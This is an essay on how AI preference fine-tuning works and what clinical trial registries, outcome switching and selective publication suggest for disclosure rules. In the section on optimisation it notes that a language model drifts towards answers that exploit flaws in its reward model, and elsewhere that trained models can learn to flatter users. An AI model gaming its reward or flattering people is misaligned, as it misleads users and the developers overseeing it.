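# Fine-tuning disclosure for AI models: what the record of clinical trial registries suggests

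## Preference training, selective reporting and trial registries

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained AI model to change how it behaves. Chatbot makers depend on it because a language model trained only to predict the next word across a very large body of text makes a poor assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models completed the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 gave the right name, then continued with fragments of legislation and calendar trivia. Tülu 3, a fine-tuned model, gave the name and the dates of the president's two terms, then stopped.

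Much of this change comes from preference training, in which developers fine-tune a model on judgments by people or other models about which of several answers is better. It affects how readily the model refuses a request, how long its answers are and how much it flatters the user. Millions of people use the finished models, but outsiders see little of how the developers made them.

Medicine has dealt with a similar imbalance for decades. The sponsor of a clinical trial (the company, university or agency responsible for it) holds all the data, while doctors and patients see what the sponsor publishes. Some sponsors hid results or changed what they had set out to measure. Journals and legislators responded with public registries, publication rules and reporting laws, and researchers have since studied how well these worked. People designing disclosure rules for AI developers can learn from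 that record, though the comparison has limits.

### The steps of preference training

The standard method dates from 2022, when OpenAI described how it had turned its GPT-3 model into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives numbers for each step. It is still a convenient guide, although developers have since added other kinds of training, such as mathematics and programming tasks whose answers a computer can check.

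Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, after a screening test, to write example answers to prompts. The roughly 13,000 prompts came from OpenAI's customers and the contractors themselves, and GPT-3 learned to imitate the answers. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical case in which a student asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment, and the example answer is a polite apology with a new date. Today another model often writes the examples, because strong models produce better ones at scale than most people can. The developer has every example on file and knows who or what wrote it, which nobody can work out by talking to the finished model.

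**Rater instructions.** Next the developer tells its raters what to look for. Lambert describes these instructions as intricate documents, full of corner cases and priorities, which the developer negotiates with the company that supplies the raters. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when judging the finished models. A reader who knew only the second set of priorities would have misjudged what the training rewarded, and the difference is public only because OpenAI chose to publish it. OpenAI and Anthropic now also publish long statements of how their models ought to behave. These help, but Lambert points out that outsiders do not know how such a statement translates into the collection of data.

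In preference training, a rater reads a prompt with two or more answers and picks the best one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset. Asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The rater preferred the second answer. A preferred answer only has to be better than the others shown, so it may not be correct.

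For InstructGPT, raters ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The data are noisy, since the raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Raters also tend to favour longer answers and answers that agree with them, and the trained model can learn both biases.

Lambert calls the collection of preference data "one of the most opaque pieces of the pipeline". The developer knows who the raters were, how often they disagreed and which batches it threw away, but these details are hard for outsiders to find out. As of 2026, no open model (one that anybody can download) has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how the developer collected them. This is partly because data suppliers' contracts often forbid publication by default, and because developers regard the data as a competitive advantage.

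**The reward model.** Optimisation requires scores for far more answers than people could read. The developer therefore trains a reward model, a second model that learns from the comparisons to give any answer a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

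The probability that a rater prefers one answer to another is modelled as the logistic function of the difference in their reward scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Zeng and colleagues explain that the formula follows from assuming that the rater perceives the worth of each answer plus some random error, and picks whichever looks better at that moment. The errors must follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities.

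The formula treats all raters as if they shared one scale of values. Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring differences in raters' expertise, attention or values can bias the scores. This weakness bears on disclosure because the preferences a reward model represents depend partly on who did the rating. A developer can score any pair of answers with its reward model, but outsiders usually cannot, so they cannot check whether it gives higher scores for length, flattery or something less obvious.

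**Optimisation.** The developer now has the language model answer a large number of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), scores the answers with the reward model and adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left to itself this process goes wrong, because the reward model is only an approximation of what people want. The language model drifts towards answers that exploit the flaws in the scoring. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which is normally the one trained on example answers:

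maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is the answer, π is the model in training and π₀ is the starting model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models differ in the probabilities they assign to answers, and is zero when they are identical. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes this difference.

A small change in β, the weight on the penalty for departing from the starting model, can greatly change the trained model's answers. In the ideal solution, the new probability of each answer is its old probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often, and one scores two points higher. The trained model prefers the higher-scoring answer by about 7 to 1 when β is 1, and by about 55 to 1 when β is 0.5. The developer chooses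 β, the prompts and the length of training, but outsiders see only their combined effect.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a common variation on the recipe that trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In place of a reward, the logistic formula uses how much more probable an answer has become than it was under the starting model. Training raises this quantity for preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

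In training on AI feedback, a model replaces the human rater. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), for example, a model compared answers using a short list of written principles, and no person labelled harmful answers. For the latest models, only the developer knows what share of the judgments came from people rather than models.

Developers usually train several versions of a model and choose one to release. They repeat the training with different settings and random starting numbers, and sometimes merge several of the resulting models. The Tülu 3 team ran roughly a thousand or more experiments and evaluations on a small version before it had its final model. The criterion for choosing affects which version is released. For Olmo 3, another model from the Allen Institute for AI, the developers preferred a version with better scores in mathematics, programming and reasoning to versions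 that did best on chat tests.

Reporting only the best of several versions also inflates the score. In the Olmo 3 project, repeated runs of the same model on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, gave scores with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions once each and announces the best result. If the noise is that large and normally distributed, the announced score will be about 2.3 points too high on average. The developer knows how many versions it tried and on which tests it compared them, but a customer who sees only the announced score cannot tell whether it is the only result or the best of fifty.

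### Registries, outcomes and switching

Researchers running clinical trials face the same temptation, since most trials measure several things. A trial of a heart drug might record deaths, heart attacks, hospital admissions, blood pressure and quality of life, each at several dates. In *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to name in advance the outcome that matters most to patients, doctors and others with a stake in the answer. This primary outcome is the trial's main test, and it normally determines how many participants the trial needs.

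"Blood pressure" is too vague to define a trial outcome. A full definition gives the measurement (systolic pressure, on a stated type of monitor), the figure used for each participant (say, the value on one date rather than the change since the start), the method of combining those figures (for instance, the mean) and the measurement date, such as 12 weeks after the start.

When a trial defines an outcome loosely, researchers can choose the exact definition later, and that choice can decide the result. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of a bleeding outcome. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of bleeding in the two groups and equals 1 when there is no difference, ranged from 0.23 to 0.94. The p-value, the chance of a difference at least that large if the treatment did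 nothing, ranged from below 0.001 to 0.89. The reanalysis showed how much the original researchers could have gained by picking a definition for its result, but not that they had done so.

Selective reporting means publishing some results and leaving out others because of what they show. It can leave a whole trial unpublished or omit single outcomes from a published one. Outcome switching means reporting different outcomes from those registered without disclosing the change. A sponsor might drop the primary outcome from the paper, demote it to secondary, promote a secondary outcome to primary, add a new outcome or change when an outcome is measured.

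Trial plans can change for good reasons, so a mismatch between plan and paper, which Prieto and colleagues estimate occurs in about a third of trials, does not by itself prove bias. In one trial that Hopewell and colleagues cite, the primary outcome was death from any cause. The trial's monitoring board noticed, in an analysis that hid which patients were on which treatment, that fewer people were dying than the planners had expected, so the trial would be too small to give an answer. The researchers then added a second primary outcome, which counted hospital admissions for heart disease as well as deaths, and disclosed the change in their report. The important questions are whether researchers knew the results when they changed the plan and whether they told the reader.

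The reason for worry is arithmetic. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant at the 5% level if a difference that large would turn up less than 5% of the time when the treatment has no effect. A trial of a useless drug with one outcome therefore has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Now let the trial measure ten independent outcomes. The chance that any one of them stays quiet is 0.95, the chance that all ten do is 0.95^10, or about 0.60, and the chance of at least one significant result is

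1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

If a treatment has no effect and a trial tests 20 independent outcomes at the 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear positive. If the sponsor reports only that outcome and presents it as the main test, readers see an ordinary positive trial with a 5% risk of a false positive, when the real risk was 64%.

Two corrections lower the figure somewhat. Half of these false alarms would make the drug look harmful, and if only those that make it look beneficial are useful to the sponsor, the chance of at least one among ten outcomes is about 22%. Outcomes in real trials also tend to be correlated, since patients who have heart attacks also go to hospital, so ten related outcomes give fewer than ten independent chances of a false alarm. But each outcome may allow several definitions and dates, as the bleeding example shows, and each of these adds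 another chance.

The remedy for selective reporting is to choose the main outcome before the data exist and record that choice where the sponsor cannot alter it unnoticed. A registry is a database, run by a third party, that holds a dated entry for each study and keeps later changes visible. The best known is ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US government maintains. Prospective registration means entering a study before it starts, which for a trial means before the first participant joins. Readers can then compare the published paper with the entry to see whether the main outcome has changed.

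Even if everyone uses a registry, it cannot repair a badly chosen outcome, and Hopewell and colleagues note that entries are often too ambiguous to show how the researchers meant to analyse their data. A registry makes switching outcomes detectable but cannot prevent it, so the effect on sponsors depends on whether somebody checks and what happens to those who fail.

An AI developer could file a comparable entry, called a fine-tuning record, which is the set of facts about a model's fine-tuning that outsiders could check. Whether that would help depends on the answers to two questions. The first is which enforcement measures changed what trial sponsors did. Medicine has tried several, including journals that refuse papers, laws with fines, and letters to named offenders. The second is which facts an auditor needs, an auditor being someone outside the developer who tests whether a model is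 as the developer says. In principle, the auditor could ask for every prompt, rating and discarded version.

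## Medical journals refuse unregistered trials, 2005

In September 2004 the editors of 11 medical journals, including *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that they would stop considering reports of unregistered trials. They acted as the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which sets common rules for its member journals. A 1997 US law already required sponsors to register certain drug trials for serious or life-threatening conditions, and the government opened ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000 to hold the entries. Registration was voluntary for most other trials, and universities had registered very few of them.

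Journal editors began refusing unregistered trials because results had been hidden. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005) note in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* that previously undisclosed safety problems with drugs such as the antidepressant paroxetine and the painkiller rofecoxib had increased public demand for information about trials. The editors were also concerned about the evidence as a whole, because medical practice usually changes in response to many trials rather than one, and a trial that nobody knows about cannot inform those changes. De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (2005) wrote in *Update on Trials Registration* that participants had put themselves at risk and deserved to know that decisions about their care rested on all the evidence, including trials that authors would rather not report.

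Researchers who began recruiting on or after 1 July 2005 had to register their trial before the first patient joined. Those with trials already under way had until 13 September. According to ICMJE's *Clinical Trials Registration*, the committee later accepted late entries for these older trials if the researchers registered before submitting a paper. It made no such exception for new trials. Each entry had 20 fields, including the treatment, the planned number of participants, and the primary outcome and when it would be measured.

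### The jump in registrations

ClinicalTrials.gov held 13,153 studies on 20 May 2005 and 22,714 on 11 October, a rise of 73%. Zarin and colleagues at the US National Library of Medicine, which runs the registry, found that new entries clustered around 13 September. Registered trials of treatments from universities, foundations and similar bodies rose from 273 in May to 4,825 in October, while those from companies rose from 2,064 to 4,734. US federal agencies, which had supplied most of the earlier entries, added comparatively few.

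The case for crediting the journals is strong, though circumstantial because nobody ran an experiment. The spike came at the editors' deadline. The 1997 law covered company trials only if they were part of a US application to test a new drug, yet company entries outside that category rose from 77 to 1,348. Registrations also peaked that month in a Japanese registry used mainly for academic trials. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*, a study of that registry, names the journals' announcement as the most important cause.

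Part of the jump was a backlog. In Japan, monthly registrations fell after the peak and stayed below 40 for about two and a half years. But ClinicalTrials.gov kept growing. By April 2007 it held more than 40,000 trials and was adding over 200 a week, up from an average of roughly 50 a week in its first five years.

The rule worked because researchers wanted to publish and editors could apply it easily. It was a gate, meaning a rule that withholds something an applicant wants until the applicant makes a disclosure. An editor had to check only whether the trial was registered before the first patient enrolled, and did not have to prove bad intent or collect a fine. It also helped that the journals acted together, since an author rejected by one could otherwise have gone to another.

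### Late and vague entries

Some companies registered their trials but typed "investigational drug" where the registry asked for the drug's name, so readers learned almost nothing. In May 2005 De Angelis and colleagues complained about this in print and warned that their journals would treat uninformative entries as inadequate. Merck had such wording in the entries for 120 of its 132 drug trials that month, but in only 1 of 184 by October. Other companies improved less. In October GlaxoSmithKline still had 48 uninformative entries among 232, and Pfizer had 32 among 299.

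Entries for the primary outcome were worse. The journals required this field, but the registry made it optional for companies, which left it blank in 24% of their new entries. Pfizer filled it in for 221 of 224 trials and Novartis for 8 of 239. Zarin and colleagues also read 657 completed entries from the ten largest drug companies. Only 31% gave both a specific measure and a time, such as death from any cause at 30 days, while 17% were as vague as "tolerability". Many of these trials had presumably not yet been submitted to a journal, so editors had not had a chance to refuse them.

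In *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome and Reported Intervention Effect*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) took a random sample of papers from 2011 to 2015, after journals had begun refusing unregistered trials, and identified 559 eligible trials. Only four were unregistered, although the search favoured papers that mentioned a registry. Researchers had registered 92 of the trials (16.5%) after completing them, and another 74 (13.2%) had no clear primary outcome in the registry. For about three in ten of these trials, readers could not use the registry to check whether the main outcome had changed.

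Late registration defeats the purpose because researchers who know their results can register whichever outcome came out best, and the paper will then match the entry. The current rule, in ICMJE's *L. Clinical Trials*, says that registering at the time of submission "meets none of these purposes". Editors may make rare exceptions, but they should publish their reasons, and the authors should explain the delay.

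Late registration is still common. Nelson, Tse and colleagues, in *Impact of ICMJE Trial Registration Policy at 20 Years*, examined 434 trial reports that appeared in PubMed, the main index of medical papers, between July and September 2024. About 17% gave no registration number. Of 100 trials checked for dates, 23 were registered late. The reports came from 322 journals, but the committee can bind only its dozen or so members. Thousands of other journals say they follow the rule, and these figures suggest that many do not check.

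In some fields, few trials are registered on time. *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy* reviews 94 trials of exercise after knee replacement, of which 13 had registered prospectively. Only 4 of those 13 reported a single primary outcome that matched an unaltered registry entry.

### Papers that differ from their entries

Surveys broadly support the estimate that about a third of papers depart from their registry entries. In an early count, Mathieu and colleagues (2009) found a mismatch in 46 of 147 adequately registered trials (31%) in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology. In *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (2015), Jones, Keil and colleagues report that 22 of the same 147 papers introduced a primary outcome that was not in the registry, and 15 left out one that was.

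Jones and colleagues gathered 27 surveys of this kind. The median rate of mismatch was again 31%, but the middle half of the surveys ranged from 17% to 45%. Among surveys that used only prospectively registered outcomes, the median was 41%. This higher figure is consistent with late entries concealing some of the switching, since authors can write them to fit the paper. Direct comparisons of timely and late entries cover too few studies to settle the question.

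*Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications*, a 2023 meta-analysis, pooled 70 surveys covering 6,314 studies, nearly all of them medical. It estimated that, on average, between 29% and 37% of studies had a changed primary outcome. The prediction interval, which indicates what another survey might find, was much wider, from 10% to 68%. Between 50% and 75% of studies had a mismatch in a secondary outcome. More recent surveys did not find noticeably lower rates than older ones.

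These figures count all mismatches, including any that authors may have explained. Many surveys did not record whether the paper disclosed the change or which version of the registry entry the survey used. Where surveys checked for disclosure, the pooled estimate was that only 4% to 19% of studies with a mismatch had acknowledged one. Between 49% and 66% of the changes favoured a statistically significant result. This fits the suspicion that some authors switch outcomes to get a better result, but it's hard to say what share of changes would favour significance if all of them were innocent.

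Chen and colleagues examined whether trials that changed their primary outcomes reported more favourable results. Of the 389 trials with a usable registry entry, 130 had changed a primary outcome, most often by dropping it or no longer labelling it as primary. On average, these trials reported treatment effects 16% larger than the others. When the team excluded trials with more than two treatment groups, the difference fell to 4% and could easily have been due to chance. The evidence therefore only suggests that changing outcomes inflates results, and it does not show whether registration itself changed what trials found.

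The newest counts do not clearly show improvement. Nelson and colleagues compared 135 published primary outcomes with the registry and found that 25 (18.5%) disagreed. This rate is lower than one in three, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Nelson and colleagues counted outcomes rather than trials, and a trial with several primary outcomes has several chances of a mismatch. Strikić and Pranić (2025), in *Completeness and changes in data reporting pharmacological interventions to treat COVID-19*, found that 16 of 68 papers (24%) omitted a registered primary outcome.

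### What version histories reveal

A reader who compares a paper with only the latest registry entry can miss a switched outcome. Researchers may edit an entry at any time because details such as completion dates change. Suppose they register pain at 12 weeks as their primary outcome, find no effect, change the entry to pain at 4 weeks and publish that result. The paper matches the current entry, and a reader has to open an earlier version, which the registry keeps, to discover the switch.

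*Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (Holst, Haslberger and colleagues, 2023) used the full registry histories of 1,746 randomised trials at German university medical centres to compare their primary outcomes at the start of the trial, at completion, at publication and in the latest version. In 393 trials (23%), the entry for the primary outcome had changed after the start. In 142 (8%), the change was major, meaning that researchers had added or dropped a primary outcome, or had swapped primary and secondary outcomes.

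The team then read the papers for 292 of these trials. In 120 (41%), the paper differed from the latest entry. In another 41 (14%), the paper matched the latest entry, but the entry's history contained a change. Anyone who checked only the latest entry would have missed a quarter of the trials with changes, although most of the hidden changes were minor. Two of the 161 papers on trials with any change mentioned it.

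Software can do part of this work. *Analysis of clinical trial registry entry histories using the novel R package cthist* describes a program that downloads every version of an entry and flags each edit to an outcome. It flags corrected typing errors as well as swapped outcomes, so a person still has to judge which edits matter. That judgment can be difficult. Reviewers in the German study scored 0.81 for agreement when they compared versions of an entry, but only 0.46 when they compared entries with papers, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some papers did not specify which outcome was primary. Deciding whether an outcome has changed takes expertise and sometimes debate, whereas an editor can check a registration date in a minute.

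Many edits are legitimate. Holst and colleagues classed a change from "seizure rate" to "seizure rate as recorded by family members" as minor, and it makes the entry more useful. Entries had changed for 47% of company-sponsored trials and 14% of others, but the team suggests that this could reflect better reporting by companies. Strikić and Pranić found that the primary outcome changed between the first and last versions of 87 out of 122 COVID-19 trials (71%). Researchers designed many of those trials in the first months of a new disease, and some of their plans probably needed correcting.

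The timing of an edit helps to separate good reasons from bad ones, but it isn't conclusive. *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* (Forbes, Lackey and colleagues, 2026) compared the first and latest registry entries of 54 trials and found substantive changes in 51 (94%), counting added detail and changes to secondary outcomes. In 26 trials (48%), the changes were likely to affect how readers interpret a primary outcome. Of the 51 trials with substantive changes, 31 had changes recorded after the trial's primary completion date and 19 after publication. For 46 of the 51, neither the registry nor the published paper acknowledged a change.

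Those late dates are a reason for suspicion, but they show only when somebody edited the entry, and the decision may have come earlier. Researchers may also keep adding data after the official completion date, so an edit made after that date could still precede any look at the results. A short, dated explanation of each edit would resolve many of these cases. A fine-tuning record would also need a visible edit history, because if an AI developer could overwrite its entry, an auditor could confirm only that the latest version matched the developer's latest account.

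### Cohort studies, which need not register

In a cohort study, researchers follow groups of patients without deciding who receives which treatment. The ICMJE encourages registration of such studies but does not require it. *Outcome switching in cohort studies of interventions*, published in the *BMJ*, examined 124 cohort studies registered within a month of starting. Only 30 (24%) had fully defined their primary outcomes. Sixty (48%) switched outcomes between registry and paper, and two of those explained why. In 57 studies, the switch involved more than omitting an outcome, and in 44 of these (77%) it favoured a statistically significant result.

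These researchers stuck to their plans no better than those running trials, even though they had registered voluntarily. Their rate of switching is somewhat above the 41% median for prospectively registered trials, but the surveys define a switch too differently for the gap to mean much. The journals' requirement greatly increased the number of trials in registries. It did much less to make researchers report what they had registered, probably because few people compare the registry entry with the published paper. Holst and colleagues cite a survey in which only a minority of peer reviewers had looked at the registry entry.

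## Trial results before and after registration: heart disease and antidepressants

Published results in some areas of medicine became less favourable as registration spread, which is what we would expect if registration stops researchers from picking a flattering outcome after seeing the results or leaving a trial that went badly unpublished. It is harder to say how much of the change registration caused, because medicine adopted several reforms within a few years and trials were not randomly assigned to register.

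### Large heart trials, 1970 to 2012

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examines trials supported by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government funder, between 1970 and 2012. To be included, a trial had to test a drug or dietary supplement in adults, assign patients to treatments at random and cost more than $500,000 a year. Its primary outcome had to be death, a cardiovascular event such as a heart attack, or a risk factor such as high blood pressure. Fifty-five trials met these conditions.

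The cost threshold was meant to limit the effect of unpublished trials. Small trials with disappointing results often never reach a journal, so a count of published results depends partly on which trials were published. An earlier NHLBI analysis had found that 97% of trials this expensive were published, so unpublished trials could have had little effect on the trend.

For each trial, Kaplan and Irvin recalculated the relative risk, which is the risk of the outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it. They called a result null if the 95% confidence interval included 1, meaning that the data were compatible with no effect. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a benefit on the primary outcome, 12 were null and one showed harm. Of the 25 published in 2000 or later, 2 (8%) showed a benefit, 22 were null and one showed harm. A difference this large would be very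 unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0005).

Before publishing their results, investigators registered all 25 of the later trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000, but none of the 30 earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that the earlier investigators could measure many outcomes and report whichever looked best, while the later ones had to declare a primary outcome. Seven of the earlier papers did not specify a primary outcome, but every later paper did.

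The later trials' other outcomes offer some support for this idea. Twelve of the 25 reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure that was not the primary outcome. If investigators had been free to make that measure the primary outcome, almost half of the trials could have reported a success, close to the earlier 57%. However, some of these benefits may be chance findings, and Kaplan and Irvin had no direct evidence that earlier investigators had switched outcomes.

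Kaplan and Irvin call the later trials preregistered, but they mean registered before publication, not before the trial began. According to their tables, 18 of the 25 trials started before 2000, when the registry did not yet exist. Two of these, the Women's Health Study trials of aspirin and vitamin E, started in 1991. Only one of the 18 showed a benefit. Registration cannot have shaped the original design of these trials, though it may still have constrained the investigators if they registered before seeing their results.

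### Rival explanations for the heart results

Kaplan and Irvin could test some other explanations for the drop in reported benefits. Placebos were the comparison in 60% of the older trials and 64% of the later ones, so the drop is unlikely to come from newer trials comparing treatments with effective drugs, which would make a benefit harder to show. Better-run trials are also an unlikely cause, since greater precision should make real benefits easier to detect.

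Kaplan and Irvin could not fairly compare company funding in the earlier and later trials, because the older papers often did not disclose it. Companies had contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials. Kaplan and Irvin argue that company involvement would push results towards benefit, but the results moved away from benefit.

Perhaps researchers had already made the easy gains. Kaplan and Irvin doubt this because nearly all the treatments had been studied before and had regulatory approval. Their reply is not fully convincing, since a drug approved for one use can still fail to prevent heart attacks. The list of trials also gives the idea some support. Successful older trials tested beta-blockers after a heart attack, clot-dissolving drugs and treatment for high blood pressure in older people. Many later trials tested less direct approaches, such as vitamin E, oestrogen, omega-3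 fatty acids and an antibiotic.

Kaplan and Irvin could not rule out a related explanation, that background care had improved. A patient who joined a trial in 2005 was probably already receiving treatments proven in earlier decades, which left less for a new one to add.

The main outcomes that trials measured also changed. By a count from the paper's tables, 16 of the 30 older trials used a measure such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. This change does not explain the drop in the share of trials showing a benefit, even though it is usually easier to change such a measure than to prevent a death. The drop was at least as steep among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, where 7 of 14 showed a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 did afterwards.

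Trial size may have played a part. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 very large trials from many fields, of which 33 (28%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Compared with that rate, the older heart trials succeeded unusually often and the later ones unusually rarely.

Other changes came at almost the same time as the registry. The CONSORT guidelines for reporting trials appeared in 1996 and were expanded in 2001. The NHLBI also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. With 55 trials and several simultaneous changes, no statistical adjustment could isolate the effect of registration, and Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused the difference in results.

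### Antidepressants and the regulator's file

A before-and-after count compares different treatments in different decades. Comparing two accounts of the same trial is more informative, and for new drugs in the United States, reviews by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, provide a second account. A company that wants to sell a drug must give the FDA the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials. The FDA also receives the plan for each trial before it starts, so it knows which trials took place and what each was meant to measure, regardless of what the company later publishes. FDA staff judge each trial against its original primary outcome, and the agency publishes their reviews when it approves a drug.

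This file is more complete than a public registry was at the time, because a company could not get its drug approved without supplying it. To check whether an AI developer had announced only its best results, an auditor would need a similar file, given to a third party before the announcement. Even in medicine, researchers have used the file only for drugs that won approval, and it does not cover trials that companies run after a drug goes on sale.

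In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues used these reviews to check the published record on 12 antidepressants. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022), Turner, Cipriani and colleagues did the same for four newer drugs, approved between 2008 and 2013, and compared the two groups of drugs.

The older group comprised 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged about half of the trials positive, meaning that the drug clearly beat placebo on the primary outcome. Ioannidis (2008), in *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, notes that all but one of the positive trials appeared in journals. Of the 37 trials that were not positive, companies left 22 unpublished and published 11 as if they were positive, typically by emphasizing another finding that was significant. Only 4 appeared with results that matched the FDA's judgment. A doctor who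 read every published paper would have thought that more than nine in ten trials had succeeded.

Selective publication also made the drugs look more effective. The researchers measured each drug's advantage over placebo as a standardised effect size, which divides the difference between the two groups' average scores by the spread of patients' scores. The average effect size was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the published figure was about a third too high.

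The distortion varied by drug. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, which reused the 2008 data, the effect size in the FDA's file was 10% lower than the published one for fluoxetine (Prozac) and 41% lower for nefazodone. Doctors who used the journals to choose between antidepressants therefore relied on a partly misleading ranking.

| | Older drugs (74 trials) | Newer drugs (30 trials) |
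|---|---|---|
| Trials the FDA did not judge positive | 37 | 15 |
| Of these, unpublished | 22 | 6 |
| Published as if positive | 11 | 2 |
| Published in agreement with the FDA | 4 (11%) | 7 (47%) |
| Average effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Average effect size in FDA reviews | 0.31 | 0.24 |

Reporting was better for the newer drugs, though still poor. All 15 positive trials appeared in journals, but fewer than half of the others were published in a form that matched the FDA's judgment. The inflation of the average effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and it disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. They point out that those are the doses that worked, so companies had little reason to hide their results.

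Neither of two desvenlafaxine trials found a significant effect on its own, but the company published them as a success. It combined them in a single paper and changed the planned method of accounting for patients who dropped out, which produced a significant result. This result appeared in the paper's summary, while the separate, non-significant results began on the fifth page of the results section. When Turner and colleagues pooled the two trials using the planned method, the effect size was 0.10 and chance could easily explain it.

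The paper's list of trials gives no registry number for any of the six unpublished trials, five of which tested vilazodone. Of the 15 trials that were not positive, 8 had a registry number, and 6 of those were published in agreement with the FDA. Only one of the 7 without a number was. One would expect this pattern if registration made trials harder to hide. But the numbers are tiny, most of the trials without a number tested a single drug, and the list does not show whether those with a number had registered on time.

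Turner and colleagues think that registration and the 2007 US law on trial reporting probably played a major part in the improvement, but they accept that it might have happened anyway. Lawsuits and critical papers, including their own in 2008, had made antidepressants a notorious case, and a public scorecard had begun to rank companies on openness. The newer trials were also larger, with a median of 440 patients compared with 148 in the older ones, and large trials are harder to leave unpublished.

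### Other drugs, before and after 2007

One research group used the FDA's file in two studies that looked beyond antidepressants. Both divided trials by whether the 2007 law applied to them. Because that law required companies to post results as well as register trials, these comparisons cannot separate the effects of the two requirements.

Phillips, Desai and colleagues (2017), in *Association of the FDA Amendment Act with trial registration*, examined 183 trials of new drugs for heart disease and diabetes. The share registered rose from 70% before the Act to 100% after it. Among published trials, the share whose conclusions agreed with the FDA's rose from 84% to 97%, and those that disagreed all presented the drug more favorably than the FDA had. Of the trials that were equivocal or negative, 2 of 25 were published with conclusions that agreed with the FDA's before the Act, compared with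 5 of 7 after it.

Companies also had fewer disappointing trials to report, because the FDA judged 91% of the later trials positive, compared with 76% of the earlier ones. This would have raised the overall rate of agreement even if companies had behaved as before. The NHLBI trials showed the opposite trend, with benefits becoming rare. The two samples differ, since one contains company trials of drugs that won approval and the other publicly funded trials, but the contrast shows that disclosure can improve without a fall in positive results.

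The results for drugs in neurology and psychiatry were similar. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) covered 142 trials. Before the law, positive trials were about 2.5 times as likely as others to be published without a misleading interpretation. Afterwards the ratio was 1.2, and chance could explain the difference that remained. Only 41 of the trials were in the later group. The sample also includes trials of three of the four newer antidepressants in Turner and colleagues' study, so the two studies' evidence partly overlaps.

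### Registered and unregistered trials compared

Comparing registered and unregistered trials from the same period avoids having to compare different decades. In *Association between trial registration and positive study findings*, Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues (2017) examined 1,122 randomised trials published in December 2012. Of the 593 registered trials, 52.1% reported a positive primary outcome, compared with 60.9% of the 529 unregistered ones. After adjustment for size, funding and several design features, registered trials were 13% less likely to be positive, with a confidence interval from 2% to 22%.

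The timing of registration casts doubt on the idea that registering a trial makes a positive result less likely. If committing in advance had that effect, trials registered on time should have had fewer positive results than those registered late, but the rates were 52.3% and 52.0% respectively. Careful research teams may be both more likely to register and less likely to overstate their findings. Registered trials were also larger than unregistered ones and described their methods more fully. Odutayo and colleagues concluded that there was little evidence of a difference in positive findings between registered and unregistered trials.

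Studies of single fields or groups of journals disagree:

- In *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration policy*, 89% of unregistered trials had favourable findings, against 64% of registered ones, but only 35 trials were unregistered.
- *Trial registration of abstracts from the American Society of Anesthesiologists Meetings 2010–2016* gives 67% positive for trials registered on time and 73% for the rest, a gap that could be due to chance.
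- For acupuncture, *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin* reports almost no difference, with significant results in 53% of registered trials and 56% of unregistered ones.

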